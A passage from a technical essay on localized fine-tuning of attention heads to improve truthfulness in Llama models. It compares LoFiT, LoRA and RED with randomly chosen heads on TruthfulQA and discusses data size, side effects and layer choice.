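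The number of heads should also matter, since a larger random set is more likely to include a good one. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because LoFiT edited at least as many heads as Wang and Veitch, and its random sets still did worse on TruthfulQA.

Data size is the least tested of the four. With few examples, an optimiser may find an edit at a poor head that fits the training questions but fails on new ones. Yin and colleagues found that LoFiT beat LoRA and RED with 100 examples or fewer, and that the three methods were comparable with 300 or more. Limiting the edit to certain heads seems to help most when data is scarce, but choosing the same number of heads at random might help just as much.

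Nobody seems to have repeated Wang and Veitch's experiment on another model or behaviour, so their finding that random heads suffice rests on one 7-billion-parameter model and one benchmark. However, the finding exposes a general flaw in inferring where a behaviour is located from where an edit works.

### When only a working edit is needed

Making answers more truthful doesn't require knowing where truthfulness is located. With thousands of training pairs and a flexible edit at 16 or more heads, it makes sense to train at a few random sets of heads before ranking them. If the random sets match the selected heads on held-out free answers, the ranking adds nothing to that result. Random search could even work for a single head. At Wang and Veitch's success rate, doing ten training runs, each at one random head, and keeping the best would find a sufficient head about 90% of the time.

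LoFiT's results favour selecting heads when the edit is a constant offset trained on a few hundred examples. LoFiT also had few side effects. After training on TruthfulQA, Llama 2-7B-Chat averaged 60.5% on three other knowledge tests with LoFiT, 58.8% with LoRA and 57.9% with RED, compared with about 60% before training. LoFiT changed far fewer parameters than the other two methods, so its milder side effects may be due more to the size of the edit than to the choice of heads.

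The choice of layer is worth checking separately from the choice of heads. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) compares small trained additions placed in different bands of layers in Llama-3.1-8B, with roughly equal numbers of trained parameters. For procedural reasoning, training the middle layers gave the best transfer to new problems, while training late layers had the most contained effects.

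Rankings can also become outdated when training changes the model's weights. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) finds that gradient-based scores better predict which components will matter after training. Outdated rankings are less of a concern for offsets at a few heads, which leave the original weights frozen.
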